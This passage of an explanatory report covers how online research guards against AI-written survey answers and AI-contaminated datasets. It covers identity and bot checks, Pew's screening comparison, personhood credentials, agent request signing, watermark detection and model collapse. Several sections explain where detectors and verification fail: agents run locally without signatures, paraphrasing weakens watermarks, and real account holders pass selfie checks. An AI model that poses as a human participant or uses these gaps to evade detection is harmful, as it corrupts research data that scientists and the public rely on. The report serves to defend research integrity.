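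| Device and location history | The account is used from a consistent place and machine | Who, or what, is operating the machine |
| Quality record across studies | Earlier answers satisfied researchers | Who wrote them, and who will write the next ones |

None of these checks shows that the account holder wrote a particular answer. A participant could pass a selfie check and then have a chatbot write the explanation in the flood study, and every entry in the platform's records would still be correct. Denison (2025), in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, says that participants who use ChatGPT on open-ended questions are a far more common threat than agents, and that they "passed all verification checks legitimately". The 7,100 AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found in chat histories also came from real account holders.

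Participants can also sell their accounts. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker identification numbers, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A platform that checks identity only at registration would not detect such a sale.

### Pew's test of matching people to voter records

Mercer's August 2026 study for Pew Research Center provides the best evidence on whether matching people to public records improves survey data. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults whom CloudResearch had recruited through Cint's Lucid marketplace. They were opt-in respondents, who had signed up for surveys themselves. Mercer then compared three ways of removing bogus respondents.

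The first used trap questions about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew made up. Mercer flagged anyone who said yes to at least one.

The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening system, which asks a few questions before the survey and checks the respondent's device, location and browser. Sentry normally turns away people who fail, but for this study it let them continue. Despite the technical checks, it relied mostly on respondents' answers. Of those who failed, 70% had given a poor open-ended answer and 47% had said yes too readily, while only 10% shared an internet address with another respondent.

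For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their name and home address and looked for them in a commercial file of nearly all registered US voters. It kept only those it could find.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 1,963 (18%) | 5,369 (48%) | 7,137 (64%) |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
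| Gave a problematic open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Presidential vote | Tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

The order effect is the extra support an answer gets when it comes first in the list. It should be close to zero if people read all the options.

Matching to the voter file made the data worse because it removed mostly good respondents. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their details, and Pew matched 73% of those to the file. About four-fifths of the people removed had declined to share their name and address. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A careful person has good reason not to give a stranger their address, and someone who says yes to everything will probably say yes to this request too.

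Among the people who gave their details, matching doesn't seem to have removed bogus respondents at a higher rate than others. The share who said yes to ten or more questions was 12% both in that whole group and among those Pew found in the file. Mercer notes that some bogus respondents supplied details good enough to produce a match, though the details may have belonged to someone else.

Trap questions appear to reduce yes-saying the most partly because they remove people for saying yes. The order effect is a fairer comparison, and on that measure trap questions did about as well as Sentry while removing far fewer people. Mercer could not measure how many genuine respondents each method removed.

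All three methods moved the vote estimate further from the actual result, a Trump win by about two points. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had hidden a surplus of Harris supporters among the genuine respondents. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to everything favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. A researcher therefore can't judge a screening method by whether it brings an estimate closer to the truth alone.

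Pew's survey did not test matching participants to voter records against AI agents. Pew ran it a year before Westwood published his paper, and only about 1% of the open-ended answers looked AI-written. Matching might work better against an agent with an invented persona, because the persona would have no voter record. But it would still remove people who value their privacy.

### What the companies say they do

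Prolific says new participants go through more than 50 verification steps. According to Denison, they must show a government identity document and take a live video selfie, and software from the company Entrust compares the two. Prolific also checks phone numbers and refuses people who hide their location with a VPN. Later, it asks participants for another selfie without warning and gives them one hour to take it. Participants who fail this check lose their account immediately, and those who miss the deadline have to repeat the whole registration.

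The surprise selfie makes it much harder to rent out an account, because the owner has to be available to take it. It doesn't stop an owner from running an AI agent at home. Denison puts the fraud rate of the selfie technology below 0.1%. If that rate applied to Prolific's whole pool of about 200,000 people, up to 200 accounts could still be false.

Prolific's claim of 100% accuracy is about the bot check it runs during surveys, not its identity checks. The claim comes from the in-house test in which the check caught five agents every time and flagged no people. Gordon explains that the team chose participants with the highest approval ratings to make sure they were human. It is reasonable to assume that such participants are human, but Zhang and colleagues used a stronger standard by testing people in person.

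Prolific has a separate check for chatbot use in open-ended answers. It reports 98.7% precision, meaning that 98.7% of the answers the check flagged in testing came from AI. Precision depends on how much of the test text came from AI. Gordon gives the false-positive rate as 0.6%. At that rate, if only 1% of answers came from AI, about 63% of the flags would be correct even if the check caught every AI answer.

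CloudResearch says that its Connect panel requires a government identity document and a matching selfie, and monitors devices, typing and mouse movements. CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research*, written a week after Westwood's paper appeared, reports "zero confirmed cases" of autonomous AI agents among 300 million surveys reviewed in a year. It concedes that someone could use a stolen identity or a compromised account. The figure of zero also appears to conflict with the claim, in a promotional video on the same page, that people are using AI tools and agents to flood surveys with responses "by the thousands".

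Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) says that every member must have a US mobile number from a paid carrier, which excludes free internet numbers. The company also compares members' details with public sources such as the voter file, checks that they take surveys from where they registered, and watches for implausible changes in their answers over weeks and months. It limits how many surveys they can take.

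Verasight combines record matching with other checks, and people who join a panel expect to give their details, so Pew's result doesn't show that Verasight's record matching fails. But people unwilling to give their details never join, so a researcher who uses the panel can't see who is missing from it.

### What outsiders have been able to verify

In Zhang and colleagues' AI tests, failure rates on the three companies' panels ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 10.8% on Connect. The differences were not statistically significant, so these results don't show that requiring a passport and a selfie keeps out more AI than requiring a phone contract. The sample from Cint's Theorem had a failure rate of 11.8%, which also did not differ significantly from Prolific's, but that sample had only 76 people.

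The Connect result doesn't necessarily contradict CloudResearch's claim of zero confirmed agents, because a person who pastes in answers can also fail the tests. CloudResearch says it catches people doing this every day. Its claim also covers only agents that its own methods could confirm.

Zhang and colleagues' favourable conclusion about enrolment procedures is more independent than Gordon's count of agents on ten platforms because, according to Retraction Watch, two of the count's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise the company.

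None of these studies tried to register false participants, so they don't independently confirm the companies' figures for selfie checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* recommends testing verification regularly by having security staff attack it. CloudResearch says it does this itself, but authorized tests by an outside team would provide much better evidence.

### Supervised sessions

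Watching participants answer is the only method here that gives direct evidence of who wrote an answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with their 211 in-person participants.

Supervision is expensive because it takes staff time. If the psychologist paid an assistant $30 an hour to spend 15 minutes with each of her 800 participants, supervision would cost $6,000, while paying the participants $1.50 each would cost $1,200. She would also lose people who can't attend at a set time, and those who did attend might give more generously because someone was watching.

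Phoning applicants is a cheaper compromise. In *A US-Based National Virtual Cohort of People Living With HIV*, automated checks first screen out duplicate applications and those from suspicious locations. Staff then phone each remaining applicant to confirm their identity and eligibility and go through the consent form. The call makes sense for a study that follows the same people over time, because one false participant could contaminate many rounds of data. However, it doesn't show who fills in the later questionnaires.

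Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect researchers to rely increasingly on physical signals, such as video, eye tracking and other biometrics, which they think will remain expensive to fake. They warn that "every increment of verification is an increment of surveillance". Undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries may be the most likely to refuse verification, and they are among the people online research was most useful for reaching. If the psychologist wanted to know how undocumented families cope with floods, requiring a passport scan could damage her sample more than a few AI answers would.

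### Panels recruited by random sampling

A research organisation can avoid most false sign-ups by allowing only invited households to join. It draws addresses at random from a list that covers the population and writes to invite those households. Someone with a hundred fake identities therefore has no way to enter them.

Mercer describes polls that recruit people at random as generally immune to bogus respondents. In Pew's 2023 comparison, between 1% and 2% of people in randomly recruited panels said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents. Members of randomly recruited panels also have less to gain from automating their answers, since they can't join dozens of such panels.

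Honest members of panels recruited by letter can still ask a chatbot for help, and those who want to sound articulate have the same reasons to do so as anyone else. These panels also cost more and take longer to build, because most people who receive a letter don't join and the organisation has to keep in touch with those who do. They work well for national polls, but a study that needs a few hundred people from a small, specific group within days will probably have to use an opt-in source.

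### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues proposed a version in a 2024 paper, *Personhood credentials*, which Tchernichovski and Jacoby cite. An issuer, such as a government, checks each person once and gives them a single credential to keep on a phone. When a website requests it, the phone produces a cryptographic proof that the credential is valid. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't use the pseudonyms to link their records of the same person. Someone who returns to the same website gets the same pseudonym and can't register twice.

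In an online study, a personhood credential would prevent one person from using forty accounts without giving the researcher anyone's name. It wouldn't show who answered, because a person could present a valid credential and then let an AI agent take over. It also moves the privacy problem to the issuer. The best-known issuer, World, scans people's irises, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning them in Spain. People who lack a suitable phone or document, or who distrust every available issuer, would be left out.

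In October 2026, Tchernichovski and Jacoby wrote that selling tools for proving human authenticity was an emerging industry, and that faked video and fooled sensors were still active problems. The safeguards that Prolific, CloudResearch and Verasight describe do not include personhood credentials.

### AI agents that identify themselves

Websites can also identify AI agents that sign their requests. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

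A valid signature is better evidence of an agent than any check in the previous section, because a person's ordinary browser doesn't produce one. Survey software could turn away signed agents with almost no risk of excluding a human, and participants would not have to reveal anything about themselves.

But a missing signature doesn't identify an agent, since people's requests aren't signed either. The three open agents that Rilla and colleagues tested ran on the researchers' own computer, with no company in between to sign for them. If the agent's maker cooperates and the survey software checks for signatures, they could stop a participant who casually hands a survey to a commercial agent, but not one who is determined to hide an agent. None of the three panel companies lists agent signatures among its safeguards.

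### Who pays for a bad submission

When a researcher rejects a submission on Prolific, the participant receives no pay and their quality score falls. Denison calls this a powerful deterrent, because repeated rejections cut off access to studies. He also argues that an agent could earn no more than an honest participant, since Prolific allows one study at a time and penalises implausible speed. This argument omits the main attraction of an agent, which is that its owner can do something else while it works.

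The deterrent works only if researchers reject AI-assisted submissions, and they almost never do. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. At those rates, one of the heaviest users, with about 217 assisted submissions, would get about 0.9 rejections on average, compared with 0.7 for someone with the same number of honest submissions. Researchers couldn't tell the two apart using a quality score based on rejections.

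Researchers have little financial reason to check responses more closely. If the psychologist spent two minutes checking each of her 800 explanations, at $30 an hour, it would cost her $800. If eight of them were AI-assisted, at $1.50 each, she could save $12 by rejecting them. Platforms can't simply encourage more rejections either, because a researcher who could reject responses freely could get her data without paying.

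Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine signs of AI use across many studies, since a few participants account for most of the use. This seems right, because a pattern too weak to justify rejecting one submission could be convincing after fifty. Prolific says it already investigates people who repeatedly fail its checks, even if researchers approve their work, but its chatbot check still covers only open-ended answers. Prolific also reports that an internal audit flagged 0.99% of participants for AI-generated responses, far below the 68% of weekly ChatGPT users who had used it on a study at least once.

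Prolific sometimes refunds researchers when an AI agent completes their study. According to its help page, it guarantees a double refund only when its own bot check rates a submission as "low authenticity". A "mixed" rating or the researcher's own evidence isn't enough. If each submission costs $2, the check rates four as "low authenticity", and the researcher proves that ten more came from agents, she gets $16 for the four and nothing for the ten.

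Prolific's guarantee covers only studies that use Qualtrics with the bot check switched on, and excludes researchers in Brazil, Italy and Spain. Refunds come as credit for more Prolific studies, and the terms and conditions let Prolific change or cancel the offer at any time without notice. The guarantee costs the company money when its identity checks fail, but it does not protect researchers against AI in their data.

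MTurk approved work automatically, so the researcher paid for it unless she rejected it within 30 days. Amazon closed the platform to new customers on July 30, 2026, and said existing users would not be affected. By late August, it had announced the whole service would shut on September 30. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason, so there is no basis for attributing the decision to AI answers.

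The closure also made the reputations that workers had built there useless. Honest workers who move to another platform start again without a record, and so do people whom researchers had learned to avoid. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers can see their transaction history until January 28, 2027. Researchers who need those records to check an old dataset have until then to download them.

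## Model-generated text in open datasets

When the psychologist deposits her flood data in a public archive, other researchers can download 800 donations and 800 explanations, but not the typing log or the account histories that would help show whether people wrote the explanations. They have to take the label "human" on trust.

Studies that reuse a dataset also share its errors. If ten teams analyse the psychologist's file, and 80 of its explanations came from a chatbot, all ten work with the same 80, whereas samples that each team recruited separately would contain different AI answers in different proportions. Someone who pools the ten papers as independent studies will calculate a margin of error about a third of the correct size, and pooling more papers based on the same file won't reveal the problem.

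Merging datasets can hide this kind of repetition. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports that large collections of medical images contain duplicates, near-duplicates and material that has passed through several earlier datasets, often with too little documentation to trace it. Copying can also separate data from their corrections. If the psychologist later withdraws 80 rows, a copy on another site will still have them. In an interview with Women in AI, a researcher who reviewed 30 heavily cited datasets described vague licences, duplicates and a lack of persistent identifiers (permanent reference numbers for files).

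### Crowd-written text and labels

Researchers often pay crowd workers to write or label text, then share the results as a human standard for testing software. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave an early warning about this practice in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid MTurk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract, collected 46 summaries, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

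One member of the team had published a study with nearly the same task in 2019, an advantage that most users of a dataset lack. The researchers trained a classifier on human text from that study and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 at a threshold of 98%. The researchers also logged keystrokes and found that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything. At the 98% threshold, the classifier labelled all five as human.

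The two estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only 46 summaries, and their confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. The study also covers just one task, which ChatGPT does easily, on a platform that has since closed. It still shows that a dataset's description may reveal little about whether people wrote the text, since the same kind of task on the same platform produced human text in 2019 and a mixture of human and model-generated text in 2023. A later user with only the text might have tried GPTZero, a popular general detector at the time, but it recognised just six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

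More recent evidence shows what researchers do when they notice AI text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed a language model had written. They could give more than one answer about how they handled them:

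- 25 (56.8%) excluded the responses.
- 12 (27.3%) kept them with a label.
- 11 (25.0%) set them aside for separate analysis.
- 6 (13.6%) kept some without any special treatment.

The six knew about the problem, but the 56 who had seen no AI text may have contributed more of it to shared datasets. Some of the 56 probably prevented it, but others may not have looked. Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report AI text. The sample was self-selected, so none of these figures is an estimate of how many datasets contain AI text. Most of the 44 also relied on their own judgement of style or on fast completion times, and only five used a detector.

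When researchers test a model against labels that are partly AI-written, the model can appear closer to human judgement than it is. Suppose a model agrees with human labels 80% of the time and with another model's labels 95% of the time. If crowd workers used a chatbot to produce 20% of the labels in a dataset, the measured agreement would be 83%. Everyone who tests a model on that dataset would get a similarly inflated result. Evaluating model output was the most common purpose of crowdsourcing in the survey, named by 58 of the 100 respondents.

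### Text gathered from the web

Researchers who study language often collect text that people published for other reasons. The free database wordfreq, which lists how often words occur in many languages, drew on sources such as web pages and social media. Psychologists can use word frequencies to choose words for reading experiments, since people generally recognise common words faster than rare ones.

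Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a word-frequency dataset, in 2024, so its data cover usage only up to about 2021. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer wrote that nobody had reliable information about how humans had used language since then. Speer gave the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. A psychologist who relied on the new figure could mistake a fairly rare word for a familiar one.

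AI text was only one of Speer's reasons for ending wordfreq. X and Reddit had also closed their data or made it expensive, and Speer no longer wanted to do work that could benefit generative AI. The end of wordfreq is therefore a good example of a lost research resource, but it does not measure how much AI text the web contains.

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They ran detectors on crawls from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors flag human text, and used that rate to correct the later figures. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

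Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages and reported lower figures. In its 2026 samples, about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages showed signs of AI authorship. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors and weighted their sample to match the whole archive. Those choices probably explain part of the gap. Linguists who download a web corpus today can't assume that its share of AI-generated text is known even to within a factor of two.

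Pew Research Center also found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew estimates that these make up 10–15% of each sample, and they aren't a random selection.

Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text made up 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, such as those of large platforms and institutions, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include personal pages and the sites of local clubs and small businesses. Researchers could reduce the AI text in a corpus by including only prominent sites, but they would lose much of the everyday writing that matters for studies of ordinary people.

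A 2024 study by Brooks and colleagues found that detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles as AI-generated. The researchers had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, so most of the flags on new articles were probably correct. But new articles are a small part of Wikipedia, and the figure is now two years old.

### Health data of unknown origin

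For some open datasets, nobody can establish whether the records describe real people. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, Google's data-sharing site. They found no information on when, where, why or how the records were collected. Both datasets scored zero on nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, according to QUT (2026), the university where several of the researchers work.

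Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models from these tables, and 86 review articles that cited the models. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. Another 11 had become computer or phone tools, two of which were still online, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

There are reasons to suspect that the records are artificial. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for hospital data. Papers also gave conflicting accounts of where the stroke data came from, including clinics in Bangladesh and records from the consultancy McKinsey. Some of those accounts must be false, but that doesn't prove that the patients are invented,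 and careless handling can duplicate real records. Gibson and colleagues could not verify the data, which is enough to rule out medical use, but they did not show that a person or a language model had fabricated it.

Other cases provide firmer evidence of an error, though not always of fabrication.

| Dataset | What investigators established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke and diabetes tables | Nobody can trace the records, and many are duplicates | Whether the patients exist |
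| "Droopy" stroke photographs | Many show Bell's palsy, a different condition, or celebrities | Whether any show a stroke |
| Autism photographs | The developer took unverified pictures of children from websites | How many of the labels are correct |
| An open dataset reused for lie detection | It contains no EEG recordings, though three papers used it as EEG data | How those papers obtained their results |

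The photographs of faces are real, but their labels are false or untested. Adrian Barnett, one of the audit's researchers, pointed out that the supposed stroke patients include Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, according to Retraction Watch. The uploader had described the 1,024 images as showing "different patients" despite obvious repeats. Dominy reports in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* that more than 90 papers had used the autism images by December 2025.

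The EEG case is different because the dataset itself was sound. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) reports that three papers claimed to detect deception from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity in a dataset Wolsink had helped create. She knew the dataset contained no such recordings, and a retraction decision followed within three days of a public comment.

Complaints about the stroke photographs took much longer to succeed. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was nonsense, but months passed without result. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that he then traced four of the pictures to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and that Kaggle removed the collection. The contrast suggests that a named, reachable owner is one of the most useful things a dataset can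 have.

Missing provenance is also common in datasets that nobody suspects. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a new standard and scores four well-known medical imaging datasets against it. They averaged 8% for provenance, though low scores were likely because the datasets are older than the standard. The scores are still a good reason not to treat poor documentation as a sign of fraud. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, and Gibson and colleagues chose two that already looked doubtful. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more, which should give a better idea of how common the problem is.

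### Training on model output

Contaminated datasets also become training data for new models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* that models degrade when they learn from the output of earlier models, which is called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

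When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose one person in 100 holds an unusual view about flood relief, and a model is trained on 100 people's answers. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the answers expresses the view. If none does, a second model trained only on the first one's output cannot recover it. Each generation loses a little more, and the answers become more alike.

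People don't usually throw away the original data when they add model output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether keeping it matters. Performance kept getting worse when they replaced the training data with model output in each generation, but not when they added the output to the original human data. In a simple mathematical version, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations if they replaced the data, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its initial size if they kept everything. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less degradation when they retained 10% of the original text.

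Dohmatob and colleagues later showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for a class of statistical models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error can stay within limits without shrinking to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the dispute over model collapse comes from researchers using the term to mean different things.

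The limit that Dohmatob and colleagues describe is familiar to people who analyse data, because a fixed share of AI answers biases an average by the same amount however many rows there are. Keeping the human rows stops the dataset from drifting further with each generation, but it doesn't make the combined average correct. To correct it, a researcher would need a record of where each row came from, so as to know which rows are human.

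### Snapshots, records and labels

The simplest way to avoid text from ChatGPT is to use data from before its release in November 2022. Dated snapshots have already proved useful for checking newer data, as with the old MTurk summaries and the early web crawls. A snapshot needs a trustworthy date, such as one recorded by an archive, because a file uploaded in 2021 could have been altered since. Older data can also be flawed. Web pages already included spam and machine translation, and MTurk had a wave of fraudulent respondents in 2018. Above all, a snapshot from 2021 can't show what people think or how they write in 2026.

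Better documentation would help with newer data. A dataset should at least come with its collection dates, recruitment platform, instructions about AI, and the name of someone who can answer questions. But the accuracy of documentation depends on the person who writes it. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its community to report where data come from, and the uploader of the stroke photographs could simply state that each showed a different patient.

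Dominy describes a stricter proposal, in which an outside body validates medical data and stores them in an accredited registry protected by a blockchain, a record that is very hard to alter. The validation would be valuable, but the blockchain would also preserve any false entries that got through. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy has full-time staff who check new data before adding them, which probably does more good but costs much more than letting anyone upload a file.

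Typing records would let later users test the label "human". Raw logs are the most informative, since users can reconstruct from them how an answer was written. They are also the most intrusive, because they can contain a name that a participant typed and then deleted, and a person's typing rhythm may identify them. The psychologist could instead deposit a few figures for each answer, such as the number of keystrokes, the number of characters pasted and the time taken. That would protect participants better but lose some evidence, such as the phrase "Ask ChatGPT" in Xu and Malkin's study, which was preserved only in the full log.

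She could also label suspect rows instead of deleting them, as 12 of the 44 researchers did. Labeling them only "AI" would be risky because, when AI answers are rare, most flagged rows may be genuine. It would be better to record what each check found, for example that one participant pasted 90% of the answer, another followed a hidden instruction, and a third got a score of 0.8 from a named version of a detector. Later users could then apply a stricter or looser rule and see whether the result changes, which they couldn't do if she had deleted the rows.

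### Watermarks in generated text

All of these records depend on whoever collected the data. A watermark would instead put the evidence in the text itself. The best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, slightly alters the odds of each word as the model writes.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens to check for it.

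If half the vocabulary is green each time, human text should be about half green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − 0.5T) / (0.5√T)

Human text would produce a z of 4 or more only about once in 30,000 times. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the formula becomes z = 0.4√T, so the detector needs about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, to reach 4. If a participant rewrites half of the text, the green share falls to about 60%, z falls to 0.2√T, and the detector needs 400 tokens.

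| Length of answer | z, unedited | z, half rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens (about 9 words) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 tokens | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 tokens | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 400 tokens | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Survey answers are often short. In one of the surveys that Wang and colleagues used to test detectors, the typical respondent wrote nine words in total. Even if all 12 tokens in that text were green, the watermark's z-score would be only 3.5. Predictable text is also hard to watermark because the software has few other words to choose from. Ratings and donations can't carry this kind of watermark. Velutharambath and colleagues note that paraphrasing substantially weakens existing detection methods, including watermarks.

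A watermark too weak to identify one answer could still help estimate how much of a dataset a model wrote. If the psychologist's 800 explanations average 12 tokens each, she has 9,600 tokens. If one watermarked model wrote 10% of the explanations, about 52% of all the tokens would be green instead of 50%, which gives a z of 3.9. From that excess, she could estimate the contamination rate at 10%, give or take five percentage points, without accusing any participant. This is optimistic, since participants repeat phrases from the question and the tokens aren't fully independent, but estimating a rate may be a better use of watermarks than judging individual people.

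To test for a watermark, a researcher would need the key or help from the company that holds it. Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, but a test for one company's watermark won't detect another's. People can also run open models that add no watermark. A negative result would therefore be very weak evidence that a person wrote an answer, though a positive result on a long answer would be strong evidence of AI text.

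## AI-written papers, invented references and weak findings

The psychologist's flood data will eventually lead to papers. People use the phrase "AI-generated paper" for at least four things that could happen next:

- She writes up her experiment and has a chatbot polish the English.
- Another researcher downloads her file, has software compare donations with every other column, and writes a paper about whatever is significant.
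- Someone cites a study of flood donations that a chatbot made up.
- Someone reports an experiment on 800 people that never took place.

Polishing a paper's prose with AI usually leaves the finding unchanged. Searching through real data can make a coincidence look like a discovery. An invented reference leaves a claim unsupported, which matters only as much as the claim does. An invented experiment adds evidence about people who don't exist. Polishing is the least harmful of these practices, and researchers have measured it far better than the others.

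### Counting excess words

Statisticians estimated the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same method to words in abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and compared the result with the actual share that year.

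"Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had been processed by a language model. A new research topic could also make words more common, but mostly nouns, as the pandemic did with "lockdown". Almost all the words that were more common than expected in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

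A later paper by some of the same researchers provides a good example of the arithmetic. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found the word "these" in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The excess of 17 points is a lower bound on AI use because it misses two groups: AI-edited abstracts that don't contain "these", and AI-edited abstracts that would have contained it anyway. The full calculation is:

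share of abstracts edited by AI = (observed − expected) / (frequency in AI-edited abstracts − expected)

Nobody knows how many AI-edited abstracts contain "these". Assuming that all of them do gives a better lower bound on the share of abstracts that AI edited, which is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If only 58% did, the same data would mean that AI had edited 68% of abstracts.

Kobak and colleagues raised their lower bound by counting abstracts that contained any of several marker words. Ten common words gave 13.4% for 2024, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%. Holzwarth and colleagues chose sets so large that nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one of the words, which turns the lower bound into an estimate. They estimated that AI was used in 31% of abstracts in 2024, and in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025.

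The 89% includes any paper in which a model helped with any part, from polishing one paragraph to writing the whole paper. The researchers found signs of AI in 68% of random 255-word excerpts from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

The estimate also depends on how people would have written in 2025 without AI, which is inferred from the trend in 2018–2022. Since then, some authors may have picked up words from chatbots, and others may have learned to avoid them. The method recovered the correct share to within two percentage points in a simulation, but a simulation can't test whether the earlier trend would have continued. Better support comes from a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

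The estimated share of papers with AI-generated text differs greatly between countries and fields. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 showed signs of AI, compared with 28% from the UK. Kobak and colleagues estimated that the share in 2024 was at least about 20% in computational fields and 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They caution that native English speakers may use AI as often as others but be better at noticing and deleting the words it overuses. Two teams that modelled AI text directly got 35% and 18% from the same set of early 2024 computer science abstracts, because their results depended on which models and prompts they used to generate example text.

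### What a journal's rejected papers show

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues help edit *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, so they could study papers that editors rejected as well as those that were published. For *More Versus Better* (2026), they ran the detector Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions received between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, and almost all of the growth came from papers with signs of AI writing. By the end of the period, most submissions showed these signs.

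The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT's release. The AI score is Pangram's rating of how much AI was involved in the abstract.

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors rejected 62% of papers with scores above 30% without review, compared with 43% of the rest. (The editorial describes this gap as nearly 30 points, but its own counts give 19.) However, when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use was no longer significantly related to the decision. People who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers whether or not they use it for a given paper.

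Career incentives seem to matter too. Heavily AI-written submissions grew more at business schools that had increased their output in certain journals after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005. The journal's experience is good evidence that AI has made more work for editors, but not that it has made published management research less reliable, because few heavily AI-written papers were accepted.

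### The case that it is mostly language help

Most of the AI use behind the 89% figure may be help with English, which would leave the findings unchanged. The pattern of use supports this. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use at 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% where most are. Before 2023, authors in the first group used the marker words much less often than native speakers. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally, as you would expect if people were using AI to sound more like native speakers.

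AI use is heavier in the Discussion, where authors interpret their results, than in the Methods, where they describe what they did. A meta-analyst takes numbers from a paper's results, so using AI to polish the introduction should not change a pooled estimate.

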